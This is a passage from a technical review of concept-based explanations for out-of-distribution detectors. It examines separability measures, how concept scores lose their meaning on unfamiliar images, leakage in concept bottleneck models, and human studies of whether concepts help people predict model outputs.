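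It's also hard to say how much each concept contributes to a high J when the concepts are correlated. Without correlation, fur contributes 6.25 and face contributes 1, but with correlation the total can't be split this way. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues make a similar criticism of single-number comparisons between networks and people in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). Such comparisons give the degree of agreement but not the factors behind it.

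### The same J with different concepts

A second calculation from the same formula exposes a different gap. Replace the fur and face scores, uncorrelated as in the first case, with their sum and their difference. The group averages now differ by 0.6 on the sum and 0.4 on the difference. Both new scores have a variance of 0.05, and their covariance is 0.03. Then

J = (0.6² × 0.05 + 0.4² × 0.05 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.03) / (0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.0116 / 0.0016 = 7.25

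J has not changed, because recombining the scores with an invertible matrix A loses no information and never changes J. The recombination turns d into Ad and S_w into A S_w Aᵀ, so A cancels out of dᵀ S_w⁻¹ d.

A reader can look for "furry dog skin" in a photograph, but not for "furry dog skin minus oval dog face". *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argues that a concept is interpretable only if it matches the vocabulary of the person receiving the explanation. Its example is "intraepithelial", a word that a doctor may need but a patient may find meaningless. The paper also argues that disentanglement, where each machine concept captures a single underlying factor, is not enough to make concepts interpretable. The sum and the difference are not even disentangled, because each mixes two factors, yet J is the same for them as for the original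 pair.

In practice, the search has some protection against such mixtures. The regularising term R favours concept vectors close to real image patches, and because the method takes the largest absolute value over patches, adding two concept vectors does not simply add their scores. But this protection comes from parts of the method other than the separability measure, so it can weaken when the search puts more weight on separability.

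### Whose groups the measure separates

The two groups in J are the images that the detector accepts and the images that it flags. Choi and colleagues set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID validation images, so about one ID image in twenty goes into the flagged group. Any OOD image that the detector misses goes into the accepted group.

This choice suits the aim of explaining what the detector does, including its mistakes. But high separability reflects the detector's decisions whether or not they are correct. If a detector wrongly flagged every collie with white fur, a concept that responds to white fur would separate the detector's two groups very well, and the chart for a white collie would look just as decisive as the chart for a street scene.

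Separability therefore matters most directly for simulatability, since bars that differ between the groups should help a person predict the flag. It helps much less with noticing that the flag is wrong. A user who checks only whether the bars match the profile learns nothing from a perfectly separable chart beyond the flag itself. To catch a mistake, the user has to compare the concepts with the photograph and notice, for example, that the detector rejected an obvious collie because of its coat colour. This requires understanding what each concept means.

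### What the search gains

The range of J has no natural upper limit, so Choi and colleagues report a relative score instead. For each predicted class y they compare the learned concepts C with a baseline set C′, learned for the classifier alone, and take the median over all classes:

relative separability = median of (J_y(C) − J_y(C′)) / J_y(C′)

Dividing by the baseline also removes the effect of the number of images. S_w is a total, so doubling the number of images roughly doubles its entries and halves J. The median keeps a few extreme classes from dominating the result but hides classes whose separability barely improved.

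With Places as the source of OOD images, the scores were as follows.

| Detector | Classifier-only concepts | With J_norm and J_mse | With J_sep only | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.694 | 1.892 | 2.533 | 2.756 |
| ODIN | 0.444 | 1.166 | 1.785 | 1.813 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.506 | 1.461 | 1.814 | 1.835 |
| Energy | 0.453 | 1.266 | 1.920 | 1.839 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.571 | 1.532 | 2.550 | 2.616 |

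For MSP, the score rises from 0.694 to 2.756. By the formula, 2.756 should mean that J in the median class is almost four times its baseline value. But the baseline compared with itself should score 0, and the first column contains no zeros, so the scale is uncertain, although the ordering is still informative. If both MSP figures use the same reference set, the full method raised J to roughly 2.2 times its classifier-only value (3.756 / 1.694).

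Much of the gain comes from J_norm and J_mse, which do not reward separability. This makes sense because scores that preserve what the detector relies on should tend to differ between the images it accepts and the images it flags. On Textures, adding J_sep to those two terms raised MSP's score only from 3.577 to 3.587, well within the margin of error.

The choice of auxiliary training images also affected separability more than it affected completeness. When Choi and colleagues replaced MSCOCO with altered animal photographs, Energy's separability score fell from 1.839 to 1.746 on Places and from 3.917 to 3.417 on Textures.

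The strongest evidence that separability helps a reader is the comparison of collie charts, where only the full method's bars visibly differ between flagged and accepted images. Choi and colleagues also describe their top two concepts as specific to collies, whereas the classifier-only method found more generic dog features. Both are advantages for a user, but the evidence for them is the researchers' own inspection of a few images. The finer detail also requires more concepts. Removing near-duplicates left all 100 of the full method's concepts in the collie run, compared with 44 for the classifier-only method.

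### What separability costs

For four of the five detectors, adding J_sep to J_norm and J_mse improved both separability and detection completeness on all three test collections. For the fifth, Energy, completeness fell by about 0.02 on each collection, which is small but far larger than the published margins of error. However, those margins come from resampling the test images and don't include variation from retraining the concepts.

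A more serious cost appeared when Choi and colleagues varied the weight on J_sep and measured coherency. For each concept they took the K patches that match its concept vector most closely, and averaged the inner products over all patches and concepts:

coherency = (1 / mK) Σ ⟨φ(x′), c⟩

where x′ is a patch and m is the number of concepts. Heavy weights on J_sep raised separability but lowered both completeness and coherency. At a weight of 75, coherency was 0.768. That figure matters because the researchers show users only those example patches whose inner product with the concept vector exceeds 0.8. On average, then, even a concept's closest patches would fall short of the cut-off, leaving few examples to show. Choi and colleagues conclude that users could then hardly understand what the concepts mean.

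J may conflict with coherency because it rewards any direction along which the two groups differ, whether or not a patch lies close to that direction. A blend of fur, background blur and lighting could separate the groups better than fur alone, but nobody would recognise it. Users would then find it harder to catch a detector's mistakes, because they need concepts they can check against the photograph.

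It is unclear how far this problem affects the published explanations. The experiment covered only the Energy detector, with the weights on J_norm and J_mse set to zero. The results in the table use a weight of 50 on J_sep, while the collie charts use a weight of 10, so the table's figures do not apply to the concepts in those charts. In a companion experiment, increasing the weight on J_mse improved completeness and separability without reducing coherency. A developer who wants more distinct bars would do well to increase that weight first and add J_sep sparingly.

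### Does separability track what people understand?

Direct tests of this link are hard to find. The closest comes from data visualisation. Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 20 people 40 scatterplots with the points coloured by group, and asked them to rate how good each view was. They then compared the median ratings with ten automatic measures, including one based on Fisher's method:

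LDA index = |W| / |W + B|

W and B are the within-group and between-group scatter matrices, and the vertical lines stand for determinants. For two groups, the index equals 1 / (1 + kJ), where k depends only on the group sizes, so it falls as J rises and contains the same information as J.

The index explained only 7% of the variation in ratings across all 40 plots (R² = 0.07, p = 0.11), while the accuracy of a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, explained 55%. On the breast cancer data, the only dataset with two groups, the index explained 26% (p = 0.13) and the classifier's accuracy explained 75%. On the wine and olive oil data, the index explained about half the variation. Icke and Rosenberg concluded that whether the index matches human perception depends on the dataset.

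This is a reason not to assume that people see separation the way J measures it, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each dataset supplied only ten plots. The analysis looked for a straight-line relationship, but the index flattens out near zero for all well-separated groups, so J itself might have tracked the ratings better. Most importantly, participants could see every point, while a user of the concept chart sees one image and an average, and also has to understand what the axes mean.

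Later visualisation research has also checked separation measures against human judgement. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes Sedlmair and Aupetit's evaluation of 15 such measures. *DumbleDR* (2021) names two measures as the best performers in the literature. One of them, distance consistency, counts the points that lie closer to the centre of their own group than to the centre of any other group. A very similar measure explained 52% of the variation in Icke and Rosenberg's ratings, which suggests that simple counts of misplaced points may match what people see better than J does.

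Research on neural networks has more often used class selectivity, which describes how strongly a single artificial neuron favours one class. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives the usual index:

selectivity = (π_max − π_rest) / (π_max + π_rest + ε)

where π_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class, π_rest is its average for the remaining classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.8 for collies and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of about 0.6. Unlike J, the index ignores both the spread within each class and the correlations between neurons.

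Highly selective neurons are easy to label, which can make a network seem understandable. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selectivity by penalising it during training. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks largely did not need it, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. A follow-up study found that less selective networks performed better on inputs with naturalistic corruptions. A search for highly selective features may therefore miss much of what a network relies on, including when its inputs are degraded. These experiments measured network performance but did not test whether people understand selective neurons better than unselective ones.

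Some researchers assume a link between class separability and interpretability. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) lists interpretability first among the benefits of studying class separability. The paper presents a tool that plots a network's internal activations so that users can see which classes overlap. Nine graduate students used it to find confusing images, layers and channels in a set of 25 photographs. The study did not compare more separable features with less separable ones, or measure whether participants understood either kind, so it doesn't test whether separability helps people interpret a model. One of the paper's examples counts against that claim. Among images generated from descriptions of scenery, one tight cluster had nothing in common that the researchers could identify except an urban setting.

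The most relevant recent experiment with people compared whole models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 377 participants to features from six vision models. Participants saw example images for a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image or described it in words. The researchers also measured how accurately a linear classifier could sort images into classes using each model's representation, which roughly indicates how separable the classes are. Models with higher classifier accuracy did not have more understandable features. On the clicking task, the correlation between classifier accuracy and understandability was −0.48 (p = 0.33). A measure of how tightly features focus on one part of the image predicted understandability much better.

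With only six models, this result can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. It also concerns separation between object classes, not between accepted and flagged images. Participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, although that model ranked last on the clicking task and on agreement between people's descriptions. Clearly separated bars could produce similar misplaced confidence, so an experiment would need to test whether people predict the detector's decisions correctly as well as ask how clear they find the chart.

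## Tests on models: whether concept scores keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs

A person reading a concept chart has to trust that each bar measures the concept it names. If something other than fur produces a high score for "furry dog skin" on a new kind of image, even a careful reader will draw the wrong conclusion.

Researchers can test for this problem without participants by comparing the scores with what the images contain, or by changing the data and checking whether the explanation changes too. Such tests can show whether the information in a chart is sound, but not whether it helps people, who may ignore information that is sound or recognize when it is unsound.

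### How a score can stay the same while its meaning changes

Suppose a concept vector is (1, 0) and two patches have the representations (3, 0.2) and (3, 9). Both patches score 3, but their cosines with the concept vector, which measure how closely the directions match regardless of length, are 0.998 and 0.316. The first patch is almost a pure example of the concept, while the second consists mostly of something else. If patches of the second kind are very rare in the training data, a score of 3 reliably indicates the concept there, but it may not do so on unfamiliar images, where such patches could be more common.

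Adding more concepts to the chart helps only if one of them responds to the 9. An inner product ignores any part of the representation at right angles to the concept vector, so a new feature at right angles to all the concept vectors changes no score. The network layer that Yeh and colleagues describe has 512 numbers per patch, so 100 concept vectors leave at least 412 independent directions that affect no score. High detection completeness gives some protection, but only against the kinds of novelty in the test collections.

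A score's meaning can also change when a feature becomes rarer. Suppose a "dog" score is high for 90% of images that contain a dog and 5% of images that don't. In a collection where 12% of images contain a dog, about 71% of images with a high score contain one. If only 0.5% of images contain a dog, the figure falls to about 8%, even though the model and the concept vector are the same. The 12% and 0.5% are the actual shares of dog images in Pascal and ADE20k, two collections that researchers use to build concept explanations.

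### The same model explained with different images

Many concept-based methods need a probe dataset, a set of images that people have labelled with concepts. The method runs these images through a trained model and works out which concepts go with which outputs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained the same model, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images).

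The simplest of the three kinds of explanation tested was a weighted sum of concepts that imitates the classifier's predictions. The most important concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with the ADE20k dataset, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

The second kind gives each neuron a concept label. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections (the paper's appendix counts 69). Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The appendix reports that only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their concepts, so few of the differences can be explained that way.

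The third kind learns a concept vector from images with and without the concept, so it is closest to the concept scores in Choi and colleagues' charts. For 32 concepts that the model could recognise reasonably well, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vector learned from ADE20k with the one learned from Pascal. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.078, so the two vectors for the same concept were, on average, almost at right angles.

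Two vectors can have a low cosine and still rank a collection of images identically. If the two numbers in a representation always rise and fall together in that collection, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same ranking, although their cosine is 0. The rankings differ only when an image breaks this pattern, as an unfamiliar image may well do. Two equally good vectors for "rock" could therefore rank every familiar photograph the same way but give conflicting scores to a new kind of photograph, and a user who sees only one vector's scores couldn't tell.

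Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. Their experiment varied the images used to build the explanation, not the images a user would want explained, so the conclusion goes somewhat beyond what they tested. It is still plausible, and it poses a problem for explaining OOD inputs, because nobody can collect a probe dataset for a distribution they haven't anticipated.

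To estimate how much is lost, the researchers retrained only the scene classifier's last layer on images from a probe dataset to imitate the classifier's original predictions. The retrained classifier matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. A similar test with a bird classifier and its own test images gave 89.3%. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits on what concepts from each dataset could explain.

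Choi and colleagues' method needs no concept labels, and replacing its auxiliary images barely changed detection completeness. The small change is only mildly reassuring, because two sets of concepts can be equally complete but have different meanings.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Explaining the label "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" assumes that the model can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear models to predict concepts from the representation of a standard image network. They measured success with normalised average precision, which is high when the images that show a concept get the highest scores, and which adjusts for how common each concept is.

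The median was 7.6% for the concepts commonly used to explain scene classifiers, compared with 37.5% for the scenes themselves. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The researchers also chose ten scenes at random and looked at the five most important concepts in an existing method's explanation of each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they were supposed to explain. For "bathroom", this was true of all five: toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door.

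The comparison is somewhat unfair because a whole network was trained to recognise the classes, while the concepts were scored with only a linear formula applied to features learned for another purpose. A network trained to recognise "screen door" might do much better. Even so, concept scores computed this way will often be wrong on ordinary images, before any change in distribution makes them worse.

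Choi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by finding their concepts in the classifier itself. But there are no labels to check the concept "furry dog skin" against, so its accuracy is unknown on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Checking concept names on unfamiliar images

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) run a more direct test. They build a detector called SAID from sparse autoencoders and check whether the names of its concepts fit the images that activate them.

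Chhetri and colleagues also use a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the numbers at one layer of the classifier into a list of features, then sets all but the k largest to zero. A decoder approximates the original numbers from the k that remain, and training reduces the squared difference between the two. Because each image can activate only some of the features, each feature should ideally stand for one recognisable thing. For a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, the researchers used 2,048 features per layer, with k set to 128 in two earlier layers and 384 in two later ones.

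They then averaged the features of the training images in each class. To score a new image, SAID compares its features z with the average μ for the predicted class, and averages the results over the set of layers L:

S(x) = (1 / |L|) Σ cos(z_l, μ_l)

Because SAID uses a cosine instead of an inner product, an image can't score highly just because its representation contains large numbers.

SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4% with the vision transformer on eight collections of unfamiliar kinds of image, against 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. With an older type of network, its lead was only 0.3 percentage points. Results also varied widely between collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the vision transformer version accepted 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of images from SSB-Hard, a collection whose classes resemble the familiar ones.

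The most informative layer also varied. Blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs stood out more clearly in earlier layers, and in the last layer they largely overlapped with ordinary images. A concept chart based on a single late layer could therefore look normal for a badly degraded photograph.

To name the features, the researchers showed GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, the training images that activated each feature most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "white and brown dogs". They then showed it test images with the names of each image's most active features and asked whether each name applied. The test used 200 familiar images, 200 images of unfamiliar kinds and 200 with a change in appearance, such as corruption. The names fitted familiar images more often than either group of unfamiliar ones, and the gap was larger in later layers.

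The size of the gap depends partly on how the test was designed. The unfamiliar collections included handwritten digits and medical images, and features learned from everyday photographs can hardly have names that suit these. SAID also activates the same number of features, k, for every image, even one that no feature describes. On the other hand, the researchers told GPT-5.5 to reject a name only if it clearly did not apply, so the true number of poor fits may be higher. GPT-5.5 also wrote the names it judged, and a person might judge them differently.

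### A useful warning or an unreliable label

This result can be read as encouraging, because people can tell from a name that doesn't fit that the model misrepresents the input. Someone who sees "white and brown dogs" next to a photograph of an empty street can notice the mismatch without the knowledge of the training data that Choi and colleagues thought people would lack.

A wrong name is a weaker warning that an image is unfamiliar if names are often wrong for familiar images too. Suppose, for illustration, that the top name is wrong for 20% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that 1% of images are unfamiliar. A wrong top name then raises the chance that the image is unfamiliar from 1% to only about 2.5%. Several wrong names would be stronger evidence, though each extra one adds less if a single underlying fault tends to produce them together.

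Concept names may be least reliable on the images where users most need an explanation. A clinician told that a detector flagged a scan because of "blurred edges" may waste time looking for a fault in the scanner when the feature had responded to something else.

The right reading depends largely on whether the image is unfamiliar to the person as well as the model. Anyone can see that a street contains no dogs, but a lay person can't tell whether a retinal scan shows the named feature, so a wrong name looks as convincing as a right one.

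Karmacharya and colleagues also tested only active features. They did not test whether a low score on an unfamiliar image means that the feature is absent. A concept chart may imply this when it uses a short bar for fur to justify flagging an image.

### Features that detectors miss

A user may also see a chart for an image that the detector should have flagged but didn't. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on images with small, hard-to-detect additions, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. Most methods were better at detecting an addition if its colour resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

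The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. To rule out other differences between the images, the researchers digitally recoloured some of the additions, and the pattern remained. They also trained classifiers on chest X-rays in which they had darkened the heart. Mahalanobis had detected bright squares better than dark ones on the original X-rays, but the reverse was true with these classifiers.

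Detectors that use a classifier's hidden layers lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour was dissimilar, compared with 1.5 points for those that rely mainly on its output. Anthony and colleagues suggest this is because colour corresponds to directions in which the representation varies a lot among ordinary images, and methods such as Mahalanobis give less weight to those directions. When they removed five of the most colour-sensitive directions, the gap shrank for several methods.

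The separability measure J also gives less weight to directions with a large spread. Choi and colleagues reward concepts that let them rebuild the detector's score. If the detector barely responds to black ink, a concept for it would get little reward in their search.

Anthony and colleagues tested detection, not explanations, so the effect on concept charts is an inference. But their 40 methods included Dreyer and colleagues' concept prototypes. They report that only one method, based on image generation, avoided the drop in all three of their tests on skin images. The missed marks also made the classifier less accurate, by 9 percentage points for black ink and 20 for purple ink. If a detector accepts such an image, a concept chart with an ordinary profile would give false reassurance about a clearly visible mark.

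### Correcting concepts on unfamiliar images

When a concept bottleneck model (CBM) gets concepts wrong on an unfamiliar image, a person can correct them. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first study of how such interventions work when the distribution changes.

Their main test used a standard dataset of 200 bird species and 112 concepts. They made the test images unfamiliar by adding "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels very light or very dark. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of species that three of the models identified correctly.

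| Model | Clean images, no corrections | Noisy images, no corrections | Clean images, all concepts corrected | Noisy images, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0 | 3.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM with a bypass | 71.8 | 4.3 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

The first row is strong evidence that concept values can lose their meaning. An ordinary CBM makes its predictions from its concept values alone, so the fall from 71.0% to 14.4% must come from changes in those values. The birds still had the same striped chests, but the model's values no longer reflected them.

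A post-hoc CBM takes an existing network and computes its answer from scores on concept vectors, so it is closer to Choi and colleagues' explanations. Even on clean images, its scores were poor indicators of whether a concept was present, with an average AUROC of 63%, compared with 90% for the ordinary CBM.

The final row shows what Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. Leakage is information that influences the model's answer but isn't part of what the concepts mean. Designers often allow it deliberately, because the available concepts may not determine the answer. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, for instance, the ordinary CBM's accuracy on clean images fell from 71.0% to 56.5%. The accuracy of a concept embedding model (CEM), which allows leakage, fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%.

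A CEM represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. If a user switches "striped chest" on, the model uses its "on" list for that concept. But the model computes this list from the image, so the list also carries other information about the image. The bypass in the table has a similar effect because it sends image information directly to the answer. This extra information is useful on familiar images but can be wrong on noisy ones, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove it. That is why the model with a bypass reached only 50.3% on noisy images even after every concept was corrected, although the figure varied by about 10 points between training runs.

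### Limiting the leak

The researchers' remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's list into a fixed part that is the same for every image and a part r(x) that depends on the image. It reduces the second part when the model is unsure whether the concept is present:

list for the concept = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The image-dependent part disappears at p = 0.5, while about 28% of it remains at p = 0.8 and about 92% at p = 0.99. Training also removes this part at random, so that the model learns to work without it.

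MixCEM kept most of its accuracy on clean images and responded much better to corrections on noisy ones. The largest gain was on a set of animal photographs with only a tenth of the original concepts, where its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than a CEM's. It had similar advantages when images were blurred or changed in several other ways.

Without corrections, the gains were smaller. On bird images with a quarter of the concepts and 5% noise, MixCEM identified the species correctly 29.7% of the time and a CEM 24.1%, compared with about 74.5% for both on clean images. The design makes a model easier to correct, but its initial answer on an unfamiliar image is still usually wrong.

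MixCEM also relies on the model becoming less certain about its concepts when an image is unfamiliar. This happened with the noisy bird images, but neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. If a model assigns 99% probability to a concept that isn't in the image, nearly all of the leak remains.

The 98.0% in the table also needs careful interpretation, because the bird dataset's concept labels mostly follow the species. A complete set of correct concepts nearly identifies the bird, and an ordinary CBM given that set no longer uses the photograph at all, so whoever supplies the concepts has done most of the recognition. In these tests the corrections came from the dataset and were always available, even for features that the noise might have hidden from a person. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail when a change in the image makes a concept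 impossible for an expert to recognise, because the expert then can't correct it.

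## Experiments on understanding a model from its concepts

An expert correcting a model's concepts, or anyone checking a concept chart against a photograph, must first recognise the concepts in the image. Several experiments have measured how well people do this, and whether concepts help them predict a model's output or find a feature that the model wrongly relies on. None used inputs that an OOD detector had flagged, so they mostly show what people can do with concepts under easier conditions.

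### Recognising concepts and working out the prediction

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Participants in the concept groups saw a photograph of a scene with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones that were present. The explanation was a weighted sum of those concepts. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. The screen showed the totals for four possible scenes and updated them with each tick. Participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Instead of concepts, another group saw ten images that the model had assigned to each scene.

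| Explanation | Participants | Share of present concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | 25 | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants scored 4.8 percentage points higher with eight concepts than with example images, but the standard deviations were 23.9 and 30.2 points. If those figures describe the spread between participants, the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so concepts could be much better than examples or somewhat worse.

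For the concept groups, the researchers calculated "correct predictions" from the scene with the highest total given each participant's ticks, not from the scene the participant chose. They included only images for which the true concept labels lead to the model's actual prediction, so a participant who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The whole shortfall of about 36 points therefore comes from mistakes in recognising things like beds and coffee tables.

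The photographs needed concept labels, so they presumably came from a probe dataset and not from the classifier's own training images, but they still showed ordinary homes, hotels, shops and towns. The researchers left out images on which the explanation and the model disagreed, where even someone who read the explanation perfectly would go wrong. Such cases are probably more common among unfamiliar inputs, which would make 64% an optimistic estimate for those inputs.

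### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A bar chart showed what share of the model's predictions each explanation got right. Of the participants, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32 concepts.

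This limit is based more on participants' preferences than on their performance. Accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts, nobody attempted the prediction task with 64, and there was no option between 32 and 64. Since 73% of participants preferred 16 concepts or fewer, the limit could just as well be 16. The researchers also note that developers looking for faults may accept longer explanations than lay people.

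The older methods they examined use between 112 and 1,197 concepts. Choi and colleagues' method learns 100 but displays five, which is well within the limit. However, the five bars in the collie chart are only part of the explanation, and they come without an accuracy figure. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, the eight concepts and their weights were the whole formula, and participants could see how often each formula was right.

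A reader of the collie chart also has less to do, because the model supplies the scores and the reader only has to compare bars to predict the flag. The reader needs to recognize concepts in the photograph when checking the model's scores against it. Even with eight plainly named concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present, so some apparent mismatches between a chart and a photograph will be the reader's own errors. These errors may be more common for a concept like "oval dog face" than for "bed".

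### Predicting outputs without the explanation

If people can still see an explanation when they predict a model's output, they may be able to work out the answer from it without learning anything general about the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter test. Participants study images with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict its outputs for new images without explanations. In experiments with 1,150 people, the usefulness of attribution methods, which highlight influential pixels, varied widely across three scenarios. Colin and colleagues called for explanations that offer a different kind of information.

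In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested three concept-based methods with this protocol. They recruited 531 people online, of whom 465 passed the screening. Their own method adds up the contributions of the features that feed the classifier's last layer, largest first, until the sum reproduces the prediction. It then blurs parts of the image to find a region that each feature depends on. Participants saw boxes around those regions.

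The two established methods were ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts, and CRAFT, which finds concepts recursively and measures how much the prediction depends on them. A control group saw maps of visually striking pixels, and a baseline group saw only the images and the model's outputs.

Each participant took part in one scenario with one kind of explanation. They studied 5, then 10, then 15 images, and after each batch they predicted the output for seven new ones. They could look back at the images they had studied. The utility score compares their average accuracy over the three tests with the baseline group's:

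utility = average accuracy with the explanation / average accuracy without one

The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the utility score in brackets. In the first scenario, for example, VisionLogic's group scored 74.8%, 90.0% and 91.0%, an average of 85.3%. The baseline group averaged 68.2%, so VisionLogic's utility was 85.3 / 68.2 = 1.25.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
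|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 68.2% (1.00) | 89.0% (1.00) | 85.7% (1.00) |
| Pixel maps (control) | 63.0% (0.92) | 88.8% (1.00) | 79.7% (0.93) |
| ACE | 68.7% (1.01) | 85.5% (0.96) | 80.0% (0.93) |
| CRAFT | 60.5% (0.89) | 89.4% (1.00) | 78.5% (0.92) |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% (1.25) | 98.1% (1.10) | 83.8% (0.98) |

The husky scenario tests whether people can detect a bias. In a well-known case of this kind, a classifier identified wolves by the snow in the background. People who saw no explanation predicted the model's decisions poorly, which left explanations much room to help. A box in the right place can reveal a rule like "snow means wolf" almost immediately. The group shown VisionLogic's explanations did significantly better than each of the other four groups, with p-values of 0.03 or less after correction for multiple comparisons.

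In the otter scenario, where the cues are less obvious, the baseline group was right on an average of 18.7 of the 21 test images, and VisionLogic's group averaged 20.6. VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE (p = 0.005) and CRAFT (p = 0.03), but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16). With only 18 people in VisionLogic's group, the test could easily have missed a real benefit over no explanation. The significant results in this scenario show only that VisionLogic's concepts were better than those from ACE and CRAFT.

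In the fox scenario, which is about understanding the model's failures, the baseline group scored highest, and the overall test for any difference between the five groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). One plausible reason is that a box shows which part of the image influenced the model but not how that part affected its prediction. If a classifier confuses two kinds of fox because of their ears, a box around the ears doesn't show a person which ears will lead to a mistake.

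This last result matters most for unfamiliar inputs, because a user given a flagged image is usually dealing with a possible failure. ACE and CRAFT were not significantly better than no explanation in any scenario. So even when concepts look sensible to researchers, users may learn nothing from them that they could not learn from the model's outputs.

The test images were new to the participants, but Geng and colleagues do not describe a distribution shift. Some of what participants learned might carry over to unusual images. Someone who has learned that snow means "wolf" can predict that the classifier will call a husky in the snow a wolf, but not how it will classify a horse. The method may also be less reliable than it looks, because blurring part of an image makes the image unfamiliar to the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may switch off because of the blur itself,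 rather than because something relevant has disappeared.

### Predictions with the explanation in view

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested people who had the explanation in front of them, as a person deciding about a flagged image normally would, but used text instead of images. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts without labels and classifies each text by how strongly each concept appears in it. During training, a language model tries to summarise each concept and then highlight it in other texts. Training penalises a concept when the language model's highlighting differs from the classifier's.

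In the first experiment, 42 people tried to pick out the one text in each set of four highlighted texts that did not share a concept with the others. They were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept's concepts, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. With three competing methods they were right 35% to 85% of the time, including 43% to 85% for the method of Yeh and colleagues. The participants also rated ECO-Concept's concepts highest for clarity and comprehensibility. These results concern only how recognisable the concepts are.

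The second experiment tested simulatability with 24 people on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified each text without an explanation. They then saw one method's explanation of the same text and predicted the model's output.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Method of Yeh and colleagues | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
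| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Three people answered each question, so each percentage for an explanation is based on 60 answers. ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news articles, which is far too small to rank the methods. The improvement over no explanation is larger, but participants always saw the explanation second, and some may have done better just because they read the text again. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so participants could often have read the answer off the display without learning much about why the model gave it.

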